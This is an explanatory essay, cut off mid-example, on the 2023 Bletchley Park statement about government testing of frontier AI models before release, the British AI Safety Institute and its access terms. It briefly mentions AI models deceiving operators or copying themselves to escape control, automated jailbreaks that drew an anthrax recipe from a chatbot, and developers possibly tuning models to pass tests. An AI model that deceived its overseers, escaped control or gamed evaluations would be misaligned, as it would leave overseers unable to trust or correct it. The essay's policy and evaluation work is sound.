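# The Bletchley Park agreement on government testing of frontier AI models before release

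## The summit and the British testing effort that preceded it

The Bletchley Park agreement is an understanding that governments should help test the most powerful AI models before the public can use them. Ten countries, the European Union and a group of leading AI developers reached it in November 2023, on the second and last day of the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. As chair of the summit, Britain published the agreement as a short text, *Safety Testing* (2023), which is unsigned and is not a treaty.

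By the time of the summit, Britain had spent several months building a team to test AI models, and three companies had promised it access, though in rather vague terms.

### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. GPT-4, which OpenAI sold through ChatGPT, was one in 2023. A model stops being a frontier model as stronger ones arrive. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, acknowledges that the term is contested. The department, which ran the British testing effort, used it loosely for the cutting edge of the field, and also wanted its testers to examine some narrow, single-purpose systems that could do great harm.

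The department defined an evaluation as a systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-related properties, and added that it is not a pass/fail test. The department planned to start with four areas: help a system could give to people who want to do harm, such as with cyber attacks or biological and chemical weapons; effects on society, such as bias and manipulation; the strength of a system's safeguards; and abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

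Evaluators measure both what a model can do and how well its safeguards stop people from getting it to do what the developer has forbidden. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, published in The Indian Express in 2026, describes a test of safeguards. Four government experts in London asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax, and it refused. They then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Evaluators need the public version's safeguards in place for this kind of test, but would rather have them switched off when measuring the underlying model's knowledge. "Access to a model" can therefore mean several things, and a tester with the wrong version may learn little.

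Once a model is on sale, a government can test it like anyone else with an account, but before then it needs the developer to give it access. Testing before release is more useful because the developer can still strengthen the safeguards, restrict the release or delay it before any outsider can exploit a flaw. This matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can copy published weights, so if a later test finds a flaw, the testers can warn people but the developer cannot recall the model.

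Testing before release needs to start early enough for the company to act on the results. If evaluators get the model two days before launch, they may find a serious fault that nobody at the company has time to fix.

Later tests are still necessary. The department expected to study some effects on society only after release, because the usage data and incident reports it would need do not exist before then. People also find uses for a model that no tester thought of. The department acknowledged that evaluators, whether they test before or after release, may fail to find the upper limit of what a system can do and cannot guarantee that safeguards will hold.

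### Why a government would want its own tests

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who called the summit, made the case for state testing a week before it opened. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He said they had an incentive to build the best models quickest, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". The department complained more specifically that developers' own tests had no common standard of quality and that nobody outside the companies could verify the results.

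Sunak overstated the point a little, because some outside testing before release already existed. The government's own testing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), had reported in September that ARC Evals, a non-profit organisation, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their systems before release. The evaluations concerned "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a system's capacity to copy itself and keep running without human help. But there was little outside testing, and a group that tests by arrangement with a company depends on that company for access to the model.

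The second argument, from secrecy, seems the better one. To judge whether a model's answer would bring someone closer to a working weapon, a tester has to know what works. States hold much of that knowledge and do not share it with software companies. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, to a House of Lords committee, gave a further reason, which was that national security tests could have legal ramifications for private actors. A company's staff might face such problems if, for example, they assembled weapons instructions to check a chatbot's work against them. The secrecy argument does not apply to everything on the department's list, however. A university can study bias or misinformation without any secrets, so the case for a government tester in those areas rests on independence alone.

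Sunak did not want a law to go with the tests. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", partly on the principle that government should encourage innovation and partly because ministers could hardly write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. This is a respectable position, but without legislation the government had to ask for models that a regulator with legal powers could demand.

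### The Taskforce and the promise of June 2023

Ministers announced the body that became the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and gave it an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June and reported to both Sunak and Donelan. When he started, the department had one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience in the field and had paused his doctorate to join.

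Hogarth measured progress by his team's combined years of frontier research experience, which rose from 50 by 7 September to 150 by 30 October, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its second progress report. This measured hiring rather than testing, but hiring was the hard part because the government could not match the salaries that AI companies paid. Hogarth also recruited an advisory board that included AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and security officials such as Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Eleven outside organisations signed up as partners, including ARC Evals. The Taskforce also helped set up a supercomputer at Bristol for its larger experiments.

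The Taskforce was in a hurry because Hogarth expected a handful of companies to finish training markedly stronger models in the first half of 2024. He wanted independent assessment of such models before and after deployment. He did not describe a Taskforce test of an unreleased model in either of his progress reports.

Sunak needed the companies' cooperation for this, and he relied on a promise he had announced at London Tech Week on 12 June 2023. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He added only that the access would help to build better evaluations and improve understanding of the opportunities and risks.

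The wording is vague. "Early" suggests access before public release, though Sunak did not specify this. "Priority" access could instead mean a higher usage limit on a model already on sale, or quicker answers from the company's engineers. Because "or" joins the two words, a company could keep the promise without showing the government an unreleased model. Sunak also did not say which models the promise covered, how long the testers would have them, whether the safeguards would be on, or what a company would do if the testers found something alarming. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

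Officials and ministers described the June promise in different ways over the following months. In September, Hogarth wrote that the companies had committed to "deep model access" so that his researchers could evaluate the models without constraint. On 26 October, Sunak said the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". In his second report, four days later, Hogarth described the promise as one of "early and deeper access" and wrote that the Taskforce had since been working with the companies to secure it.

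The last two statements seem to conflict. Both could be true if the Taskforce had some access by October and was negotiating for more. But early, priority, deep and privileged access differ, and none of these documents contains terms that would show which kind the companies meant.

### The two days at Bletchley Park

The summit opened on 1 November 2023 with about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. The Taskforce had prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Seven developers had published their safety policies a few days earlier, after the government encouraged them to do so.

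On the first day, twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The United States and China were among them. Sunak had invited China despite some objections, arguing that a serious strategy for AI had to involve all the leading AI powers. The governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intentionally or by accident, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

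The Bletchley Declaration placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including safety testing, on the developers of frontier systems. The signatories planned to develop testing tools and related public-sector capability, while recognising that approaches might differ from country to country. They did not agree that a government should see any model before its release.

That subject came up in a smaller session on 2 November. The governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom attended, as did the European Union. The companies present were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Neither China nor any Chinese developer took part in the resulting statement. Sunak (2023) called the group "like-minded governments and AI companies"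 in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*.

The list of companies is also mostly American. The exceptions are Mistral, which is French, and Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but has an American owner. Any scheme for testing frontier models before release would therefore deal mostly with American models.

The participants backed testing both before and after deployment, with governments helping to make sure it happened. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several participants also thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others suggested that governments should test models even earlier, during training, or that developers should in certain circumstances have to prove a model safe before deploying it, with each model passing through a series of "gates". The participants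 left these ideas for later summits in South Korea and France.

### The British and American institutes

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) on the same day, making the Taskforce permanent. Hogarth remained chair, and the research team became the institute's first staff. The government promised to maintain the Taskforce's annual funding for the rest of the decade, as long as it was still needed. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first job was to set up systems to test the powerful models expected in 2024, including open-source ones, before their launch.

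The department kept the institute's powers narrow. The institute would not act as a regulator, certify any system as safe, or be responsible for release decisions. If its staff found that a model gave real help to someone planning a poisoning, they could tell the company and ministers but could not stop the launch.

At the same time, the United States set up a counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, promised that the two bodies would work "in lockstep".

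Both institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. It would concentrate on weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, that the government risked leaving unaddressed a range of harms it had earlier given AISI to study. His concern is fair, because effects on society had been one of the four areas in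 the founding plan. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST.

The British body is much larger than CAISI. By 2026 it had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government backing, The Indian Express reported, while CAISI was to receive about $10 million that year.

Funding alone could not secure access to the companies' models. The companies had promised the Taskforce access in June, but that promise did not automatically extend to the new institute. In November 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that it would "seek" the same access for AISI, whose evaluations would depend on it. Three years later, AISI still received models before deployment under voluntary agreements with their developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

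## What the statement of 2 November 2023 says and how ministers described it

The statement that Britain issued at the end of the summit does not contain the words "access", "agree", "commit" or "voluntary", although it was an obvious place to settle what access AISI would have to unreleased models. Sunak still announced a landmark agreement to test models before their release, and over the next six weeks his government described it to Parliament in firmer terms than he had used.

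### The document and its participants

The UK government published the text under the heading "Statement by the Chair", meaning that it is the host's own account of what the meeting concluded. The host decides the final wording, but has reason to report the participants' views accurately if it wants them to attend future meetings. The governments adopted the Bletchley Declaration, by contrast, as their own text. According to the Otago Daily Times' *AI developers and govts agree on testing*, China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, signed the declaration in person.

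According to a footnote to the list of participants, "countries" includes international organisations acting within their legal powers, so the European Union counts as a country. The list has separate entries for Google and Google DeepMind, which belong to the same group, so its ten corporate names represent nine companies.

Several reports at the time counted eight companies. Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak organise the summit, posted on the day about an agreement with "eight major AI companies". Infosecurity Magazine reproduced his post and left Elon Musk's company, xAI, off its own list. *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, also omitted it. But the published text includes xAI, with the same standing as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the Otago Daily Times listed it among the companies at the second day's sessions. Perhaps xAI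 joined too late for the official briefing.

### What each clause binds anyone to do

The verbs in a text like this matter because a government that "shall" do something has taken on a duty, while one that "recognises" something has only accepted that it is true or important. The main clauses are as follows.

| Who | Verb | Matter of the clause | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | "recognised the importance of" | Governments and the developers in their countries working together to test the next generation of models | Nothing specific: no model, test or date |
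| All participants | "acknowledged" | The need for rigorous assessment of new models' risks before and after deployment | Nothing: the clause names no tester |
| All participants | "acknowledged" | Developers' responsibility to test their models and reduce the risks | Developers accept responsibility for their own tests |
| Governments | "recognise their increasing role" | Seeing that external evaluations take place for frontier models from their own countries | A government accepts a role, with no deadline or method |
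| Governments | "plan, depending on their circumstances" | Investing in public testing capability and research | A plan, with no sum of money |
| Governments | "will plan to" | Sharing evaluation outcomes with countries where the model will be deployed | A plan, if sharing is safe, secure and appropriate |
| Governments | "will plan to" | Best practices, exchanges of staff, joint research, common methods and standards | A plan, with standards to follow "in due course" |
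| Britain | "has launched" | The AI Safety Institute | Nothing further, though AISI gets a first milestone: a testing process ready for the next generation of models |
| All participants | "expressed the shared ambition" | Putting the outcomes of the session into practice | Nothing specific |

The only act in the table that anyone had completed was Britain's own.

The companies have very little to do under these clauses. They joined the governments in the statement's acknowledgements, and as developers they have a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing". That means running their own tests, which Sunak had called marking their own homework. The governments' role in external evaluation supplements this testing.

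The clause on external evaluations is the strongest in the document. The tests "should" take place both before and after deployment, and the timing has no qualifier such as "where possible". But a government's role is only to ensure that someone carries out the evaluations, and it need not employ the testers. If OpenAI arranged for a private group such as ARC Evals to examine a model, the American government could plausibly say it had ensured an external evaluation, even if no official had tested the model.

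Some of the hedging elsewhere is reasonable. The participants described evaluation as a complex technical challenge, and they could hardly have written good common standards for a science that barely existed. But this does little to excuse the lack of terms for access, because a company can promise to hand over a model four weeks before launch while the testers are still working out the details of their methods.

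### A model from California

Governments accepted a role in testing only the frontier models "developed within their countries", and only in accordance with their own law. The government of the country where a company develops its model therefore has the leading role. Sunak left the geographical limit out of his speech, and the UK government's press release also omitted it when describing governments' role in testing frontier models.

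If Anthropic or OpenAI develops a new model in California, the United States, as the home government, makes sure that the model is evaluated under American law. It may involve Britain, as a government with "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", where it thinks this appropriate. If the company is going to offer the model in Britain, the United States also plans to share the outcome with British officials, if it can do so safely, securely and appropriately.

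Britain would therefore have some claim to hear how an American test went, but no claim to the model itself. Under the text, the United States could send either a one-page summary or the full record of the test, and could do so after the launch. If nobody in America had tested the model, the United States would have no outcome to share.

Most of the other governments were in an even weaker position, since seven of the ten countries had no company on the list. Britain could cite Google DeepMind, but the document has no rule for deciding where a foreign-owned company has "developed" a model, so Britain and the United States could presumably both claim to be the home government.

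There is a decent case for giving the home government the lead. It has legal authority over the company and can more easily protect the company's secrets, and a developer would struggle to work with eleven sets of testers before every launch. The United States had also just gone further than the other participants had together. According to UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak*, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order days earlier that required AI developers to share safety results with the American government. But a home government has a stake in its companies' commercial success and may come to regard the results of a cyber or weapons test as a national secret, which would leave other countries dependent on its goodwill.

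The participants also specified that the home government's role is "without prejudice to" the responsibilities and competences of other governments to protect their citizens where frontier models are deployed. Lawyers use this phrase to preserve existing rights. Britain therefore remained free to test any model on sale in the country, or to require by law that models be tested before being sold there. The United States could not cite the statement to argue that only American testers could test American models.

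The reservation had some value for Britain, but it gave the country no new power and protected an option that ministers had decided not to use. The European Union stood to gain more because it was then negotiating its AI Act, a law with obligations for companies that offer AI in Europe.

I think the natural reading of the statement is that the chair expected AISI to test American models, since the institute's first milestone concerned the next generation of models as a whole. The participants also welcomed the institute's creation and noted the mutual benefit of working together on external evaluation before deployment. But the chair gave AISI this task without including any promise from the companies to supply what it needed.

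### What the statement leaves out

The statement does not oblige any company to give a model to a government. It sets no deadline for giving testers a model and no minimum time for testing. The participants did not specify whether testers would get the version the public would use or one with its safeguards switched off. They also did not define "deployed", so it is unclear whether giving a model to a few business customers counts as deploying it.

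The document also says little about what happens after a test. Governments plan to share outcomes with one another, but no clause covers what companies or the public may see, or what a company must do about a serious fault. Nobody gets the power to delay a release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology went slightly further in its founding paper for AISI, which said the department was developing processes for companies to respond to the institute's findings and act where governments identified risks. This was Britain's plan, and the participants had not agreed to it.

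A company could therefore remain within the text if it gave AISI a model two days before launch, set a low limit on the number of questions and ignored the results, or if it gave AISI no model at all. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported the day after the statement that it was not clear which models would be tested, or when. It also attributed the testing agreement to 27 governments, apparently confusing it with the Bletchley Declaration.

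### Sunak's speech and the press release

In his closing speech, Sunak said that like-minded governments and AI companies had "reached a landmark agreement" and would work together to test new models "before they are released". He described the partnership as resting on "a series of principles", which fairly describes the text. But listeners would have thought the companies had agreed to let governments test their models, when the participants had only recognised the importance of collaborating on tests.

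He also changed a smaller point about timing. In the statement, AISI is to be ready to assess the next generation of models, "including those which will be deployed next year". In the speech, AISI was to assess them "before they are deployed next year". Only the statement's wording leaves room for a test after launch.

According to City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*, Sunak said at the press conference that models would be monitored during training as well as before and after deployment. The statement contains nothing about training. Some participants had suggested testing at this earlier stage, and Sunak may have confused their suggestion with what the group had accepted.

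The press release, the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, is closer to the statement. It includes testing after deployment and describes the governments' role as seeing that external testing occurs. But it also says that countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan", and it quotes Sunak calling it a "historic agreement". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the web page that introduces the statement, says that the participants "have agreed to collaborate on testing", which is stronger than the wording of the statement itself.

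The other participants were more careful in their comments for the press release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he was excited to see Britain launch the institute and called for a collective effort to develop robust tests. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said governments needed the capacity to measure and monitor what AI models can do, and that he looked forward to "partnering closely" with AISI. Neither said his company would hand over a model before release.

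Five more companies commented in the UK government's separate announcement of the institute. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he looked forward to working with AISI, Nick Clegg of Meta hoped to help it develop workable benchmarks, and Brad Smith of Microsoft said his company was committed to supporting it. Amazon Web Services and Inflection offered similar support. None of the seven companies mentioned access to an unreleased model. Executives' comments in press releases tend to be bland, so this doesn't prove that the companies had promised nothing, but only the government described the promise in public that day.

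Some governments were less enthusiastic. Germany was "interestedly taking notice" of AISI's founding. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that voluntary commitments were good but would not be meaningful without more accountability. Singapore's response was the most specific. Its communications minister, Josephine Teo, announced a partnership between a Singaporean agency and AISI to build tools for evaluating frontier models. The Otago Daily Times reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, thought nobody could ever test complex algorithms exhaustively, so developers had to act quickly when problems arose.

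### The agreement to "deepen" access

In the same speech, Sunak welcomed a second agreement, "the agreement of the companies here today" to deepen Britain's privileged access to their models. This is the closest thing to a promise of access from the summit. It is separate from the statement, which is about governments in general and gives Britain no special position.

Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published any text of this second agreement. Sunak did not say what the companies would add to the access they had promised in June, or whether "deepen" meant earlier access, fewer safeguards or more help from engineers. "Deepen" is also an odd word to apply to all the companies in the room. Only Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had made the June promise, so no access to Meta's or Mistral's models had been announced.

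Reporters and researchers filled the gap in different ways:

- Kinnard (2023), in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, reported that leading companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection had agreed to deepen access to their frontier models.
- Infosecurity Magazine extended this to eight companies and specified access to future models "before they go public".
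- UKTN reported that the companies at the summit, including OpenAI and xAI, had already granted privileged access.
- The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, written about six months later, dated the commitment to before the summit and attributed it to Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.
- The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from an American non-profit organisation, went furthest, with eight companies giving early access to several governments.

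These accounts cannot all be right. They differ as one would expect if each writer was working from a speech or briefing and had no document to check.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in its founding paper for AISI that it would "seek" access for the institute, which is some evidence against a firm deal. The timing weakens that evidence. The paper's print file is time-stamped 1 November, the day before Sunak announced the second agreement, so the department may have written it before the companies gave their answer. Still, the department kept "seek" when it updated the online version in January 2024.

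The best evidence that the companies promised something is a written statement made to MPs a week after the summit, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, the department reported "a joint agreement" to test frontier models before and after their launch, and said participating companies had agreed to support independent evaluation of the next iteration of their models. It also said Britain had welcomed commitments from companies at the summit to work with AISI "to allow for pre-deployment testing". Ministers are not supposed to mislead Parliament, so the department would have taken a considerable risk by inventing these commitments. But the statement named no company and gave no terms, and the word "appropriate" before "independent evaluation" left plenty of room to dispute what the companies had agreed to.

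Donelan put it more strongly on 13 December, in evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, had said that Harvard academics were worried that a few libertarians with little regard for democracy controlled the AI companies. Donelan disagreed, and offered as proof that the companies had "voluntarily signed up" to an agreement at Bletchley Park to allow testing before deployment. The published statement has no signatures and contains no commitment to allow such testing. She may have meant the second agreement, but nobody outside the government and the companies could check what it contained.

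At least some companies probably told the government they would let AISI test models before release, because Sunak made his claim in front of them and the department repeated it to Parliament. They are much less likely to have settled the terms, since ministers would have had good reason to announce a date or a list of models if they had one. With only a vague understanding, the government could announce a deal and a company could later believe it had never promised a particular test, which is roughly how the two sides came to disagree in 2024.

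Outsiders have had little chance to check since then. In a written answer to Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, declined to say which companies had given Britain access to their latest models before release, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

### A voluntary arrangement

The press mostly understood that the arrangement had no legal force. LBC's *AI Safety Institute will make UK a ‘global hub’, Rishi Sunak says* (2023) reported that it was "currently voluntary", but also referred to the institute's "expanded powers", although it had gained none. UKTN found it unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* called it legally non-binding, but also reported that the companies had signed it and that "government regulators" would inspect their technology,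 although AISI was not a regulator. Pinsent Masons also referred to "signatories" and said that government officials would examine the models.

The Otago Daily Times was closer to the statement's wording when it reported an agreement "on the principle" that models should undergo rigorous assessment. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, was one of three civil society representatives at the summit table. Axios reported that she praised the testing commitments but warned that a handful of private companies might further entrench their dominance over the economy and social institutions.

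Reporters asked Sunak at the closing press conference whether an agreement without legislation was enough. According to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), he replied that the government had the cooperation it needed so far and that legislating would take time. He said that "binding requirements will likely be necessary" eventually, and that the institute's tests would supply the evidence for them. Data Center Dynamics reported that he repeated his earlier argument for understanding the technology before legislating.

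This order makes sense if the tests take place. But the government needed access to the models to gather evidence for a law, and without a law it depended on the companies for that access. A company that wanted to avoid regulation had some reason to cooperate, since refusing would strengthen the case for a law, but also some reason to limit what the testers saw.

The Labour Party, then in opposition, promised on the same day to make companies submit new models for independent tests before release, UKTN reported. After Labour won power, the government repeated in a January 2025 parliamentary answer that it intended to introduce binding requirements. In the same answer, it described what its predecessor had secured at Bletchley Park and at the later Seoul summit as "voluntary commitments" (UK Parliament, 2025).

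In December 2023 Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons committee, asked Donelan why there was no AI bill in the government's programme. As part of her case for waiting, she cited the agreement on testing before deployment among the things ministers had done instead. She said a law took about a year to pass, and she expected the next set of models within six months.

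## The first British tests and the companies' questions about terms, winter 2023 to 2024

AISI began testing unreleased models within about three months of the summit. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced on 5 February that his staff had "started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies", but he did not name the models or the companies. AISI had 23 technical researchers by then and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, was joining as a research director.

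In the same week, the Financial Times reported that several of the companies wanted to know how the tests were supposed to work.

### What AISI tested and what it published

On 9 February the AI Safety Institute (2024) published a paper on its approach to evaluations. Its testers start with automated sets of questions, which cover many topics in little depth, and use the results to decide what to test more closely. Experts then "red-team" the model, spending time with it as an attacker would and trying to break its safeguards. In human uplift studies, researchers compare what people can do with a model to what they can do with existing tools such as web search, because a model adds little danger if it only repeats what anyone can look up. For agent evaluations, the testers give a model tools such as a web browser and see how far it gets with a longer task.

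The subjects were close to those in the founding plan, but AISI narrowed its misuse work to cyber attacks, chemistry and biology. It left out the large-scale disinformation campaigns that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had listed three months earlier.

AISI also described research from before the summit on models already in use. Working with Faculty AI, it found that users could break a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts. On a set of 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of the models it studied rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The evidence that models helped real attackers was weaker. AISI's findings on cyber attacks, from a project with the security firm Trail of Bits, relied on experts' judgement and involved no comparison with people working without a model. AISI also noted that models made errors often enough that they might set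 a novice back.

AISI could not test every new model, so it chose which to test by estimated risk. It judged risk roughly by the amount of computing used in training and the number of people who would be able to use the model. Before release, the developer may be the only one who knows either figure, so AISI probably depended on the companies even to decide which models to ask for.

The institute planned to publish only "a select portion" of its results, and kept its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate a test. It gave developers feedback without guaranteeing its accuracy, and described itself as a "secondary check". These caveats were honest, given how young the science was, but they also gave companies an easy reason to discount results they disliked.

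The AI Safety Institute (AISI) published the first results in May 2024. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covered five models that were already public, identified by colours instead of their real names. Most of the models did about as well as experts with doctorates on more than 600 chemistry and biology questions. In hacking exercises, they could solve simple challenges meant for school pupils but struggled with those for university students. AISI also attacked the safeguards of four of the models, and all four complied with almost every harmful request at least once in five attempts.

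AISI gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute declined to say which companies' models it had tested, so customers could not tell whether the product they used had done better or worse than the others.

The public learned even less about the tests before release. In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, also from May, Hogarth wrote that AISI had tested "a frontier model" before deployment, as the chancellor had announced in the Budget. He reported "real engagement" from the companies and promised to share more in due course. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that AISI had tested 16 models in all by November. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that at least three frontier models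 had been tested before launch.

### The Financial Times report

*AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) summarised the Financial Times report for China Daily. Unnamed sources said the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault. They also urged the institute to work faster, and pointed out that no law required the companies to change or delay a product because of its findings. Another summary, by LatestLY (2024), named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and DeepMind as the companies that had volunteered for the tests.

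AISI did have some unreleased models, including Google's Gemini Ultra, according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. Google DeepMind said at the time that the British government had access to its models for research and safety purposes, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment, LatestLY reported. Three people with knowledge of the matter later told TIME that AISI had tested Gemini Ultra before its public launch, and two of them said the test had found no significant new risks.

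Gale reported that Hogarth replied in a LinkedIn post, writing that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released" and that AISI was putting this into practice. The same sentence appears in his progress report of 5 February, so he may not have written it as an answer to the Financial Times. Either way, it did not answer the companies' questions about how the tests would work.

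Hogarth also went further than the published statement, but elsewhere in the same progress report he wrote more cautiously that nine companies had agreed to "work with governments" on testing. In its paper of 9 February, AISI returned to the statement's wording.

A government spokesperson told the Financial Times that AISI would share its findings with developers "as appropriate" and would "expect" them to take any relevant action before launch. That week, the UK government published its response to a consultation on AI regulation. It said it thought countries would want some binding measures if voluntary ones proved too weak for the risk, but it did not propose to legislate yet.

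The companies' questions were fair, though they had an obvious interest in quick tests. A company planning a launch has to know whether to set aside three days or six weeks for testing, and AISI's paper gave no durations.

### The terms of access and what each side wants from them

The statement of 2 November 2023 sets no terms, so British officials had to work them out with the companies. They had already been trying for months. Sunak had secured the companies' agreement to early access at a Downing Street meeting in May 2023, TIME reported, but when he announced it in June his staff were still working out what it meant.

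Time before release is the simplest of the terms. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) said it was trying out three levels of testing. The lightest consists of automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results are concerning, testers spend another one to two weeks on manual work, such as devising new attacks. A large jump in capability leads to full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several more weeks. All three levels could therefore take more than a month, and the developer fears that a rival will launch first. To save time, AISI designs its experiments and drafts the format of its report before the model arrives.

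Testers who want more time usually have to work on an earlier version of the model, because a near-final version, which is close to what the public will use, may exist only shortly before launch. The developer may go on to change the earlier version, and may reasonably object to a bad report on a fault it was about to fix. AISI was considering doing most of its work on "proxy" models, meaning earlier versions similar enough to the final one, but it acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to define "similar enough".

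The testers also want both the version of the model the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They want to switch the other safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further), because a determined attacker might do the same. Without this access, they may mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. For the developer, however, the helpful-only version is the most dangerous one to share outside the company, because anyone who stole a tester's login could use it to get help with harmful requests.

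The hardest argument was over the weights. With a copy, a government could run the model on its own secure computers and study its internal workings as well as its answers. Through an interface, testers send questions to the company's computers and get answers back. British officials asked for the weights in 2023, and the companies refused outright, TIME reported. The weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft, and if one government got them, others would ask too. Officials found they could do the tests they wanted through an interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded it had been a mistake. Irving told TIME that AISI would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

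AISI also asked developers for regular technical discussions, including the results of their own tests. If a company's staff got a model to solve 70% of a set of problems and AISI managed only 40%, AISI would know that its methods were not bringing out the model's full ability. Information about training data matters because a model may have already seen the test questions. AISI wrote its own ten hacking challenges partly to guard against this. Developers treat much of this information as a trade secret, and may be wary of sharing it with an institute that recruits from their rivals.

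Both sides worried about confidentiality. AISI's questions went through the companies' computers, so company staff could in principle read them and adjust a model to pass. Under a compromise reported by TIME, the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not make individual testers identify themselves, while AISI would not type classified information into the models. Irving explained that his staff could instead ask about a harmless virus, since a model that gives detailed help with a harmless virus could do the same with a dangerous one.

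This is a sensible workaround, but it weakens the argument that only a government can do these tests. AISI's experts can use secret knowledge to choose their questions and judge the answers, but they cannot reveal it to the model. To protect the companies' secrets, AISI limits each test to a named list of staff and uses code names for the companies and the tests.

According to LatestLY, the companies had pledged to adjust their models if AISI found flaws, though Gale described a weaker commitment, "potentially to change things". The pledge had no legal force, so the developer still decides whether to fix a flaw, delay the launch or go ahead, and the government can only say what it expects. Developers fear that the institute's advice could become a veto, especially as it does not guarantee that the advice is accurate.

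### An invented example: two weeks with a changing model

In this invented example, a company gives AISI access to a new model on 1 March, through an interface and with the safeguards on, and plans to launch it on 15 March.

In the first three days, the testers ask the new model 100 difficult biology questions. It answers 55 correctly, gets 15 wrong and refuses 30. Without safeguards, it would score between 55 and 85, depending on how many of the refused questions it could answer correctly. The best model already on sale scored 65 without safeguards, so the testers cannot tell whether the new model is more capable.

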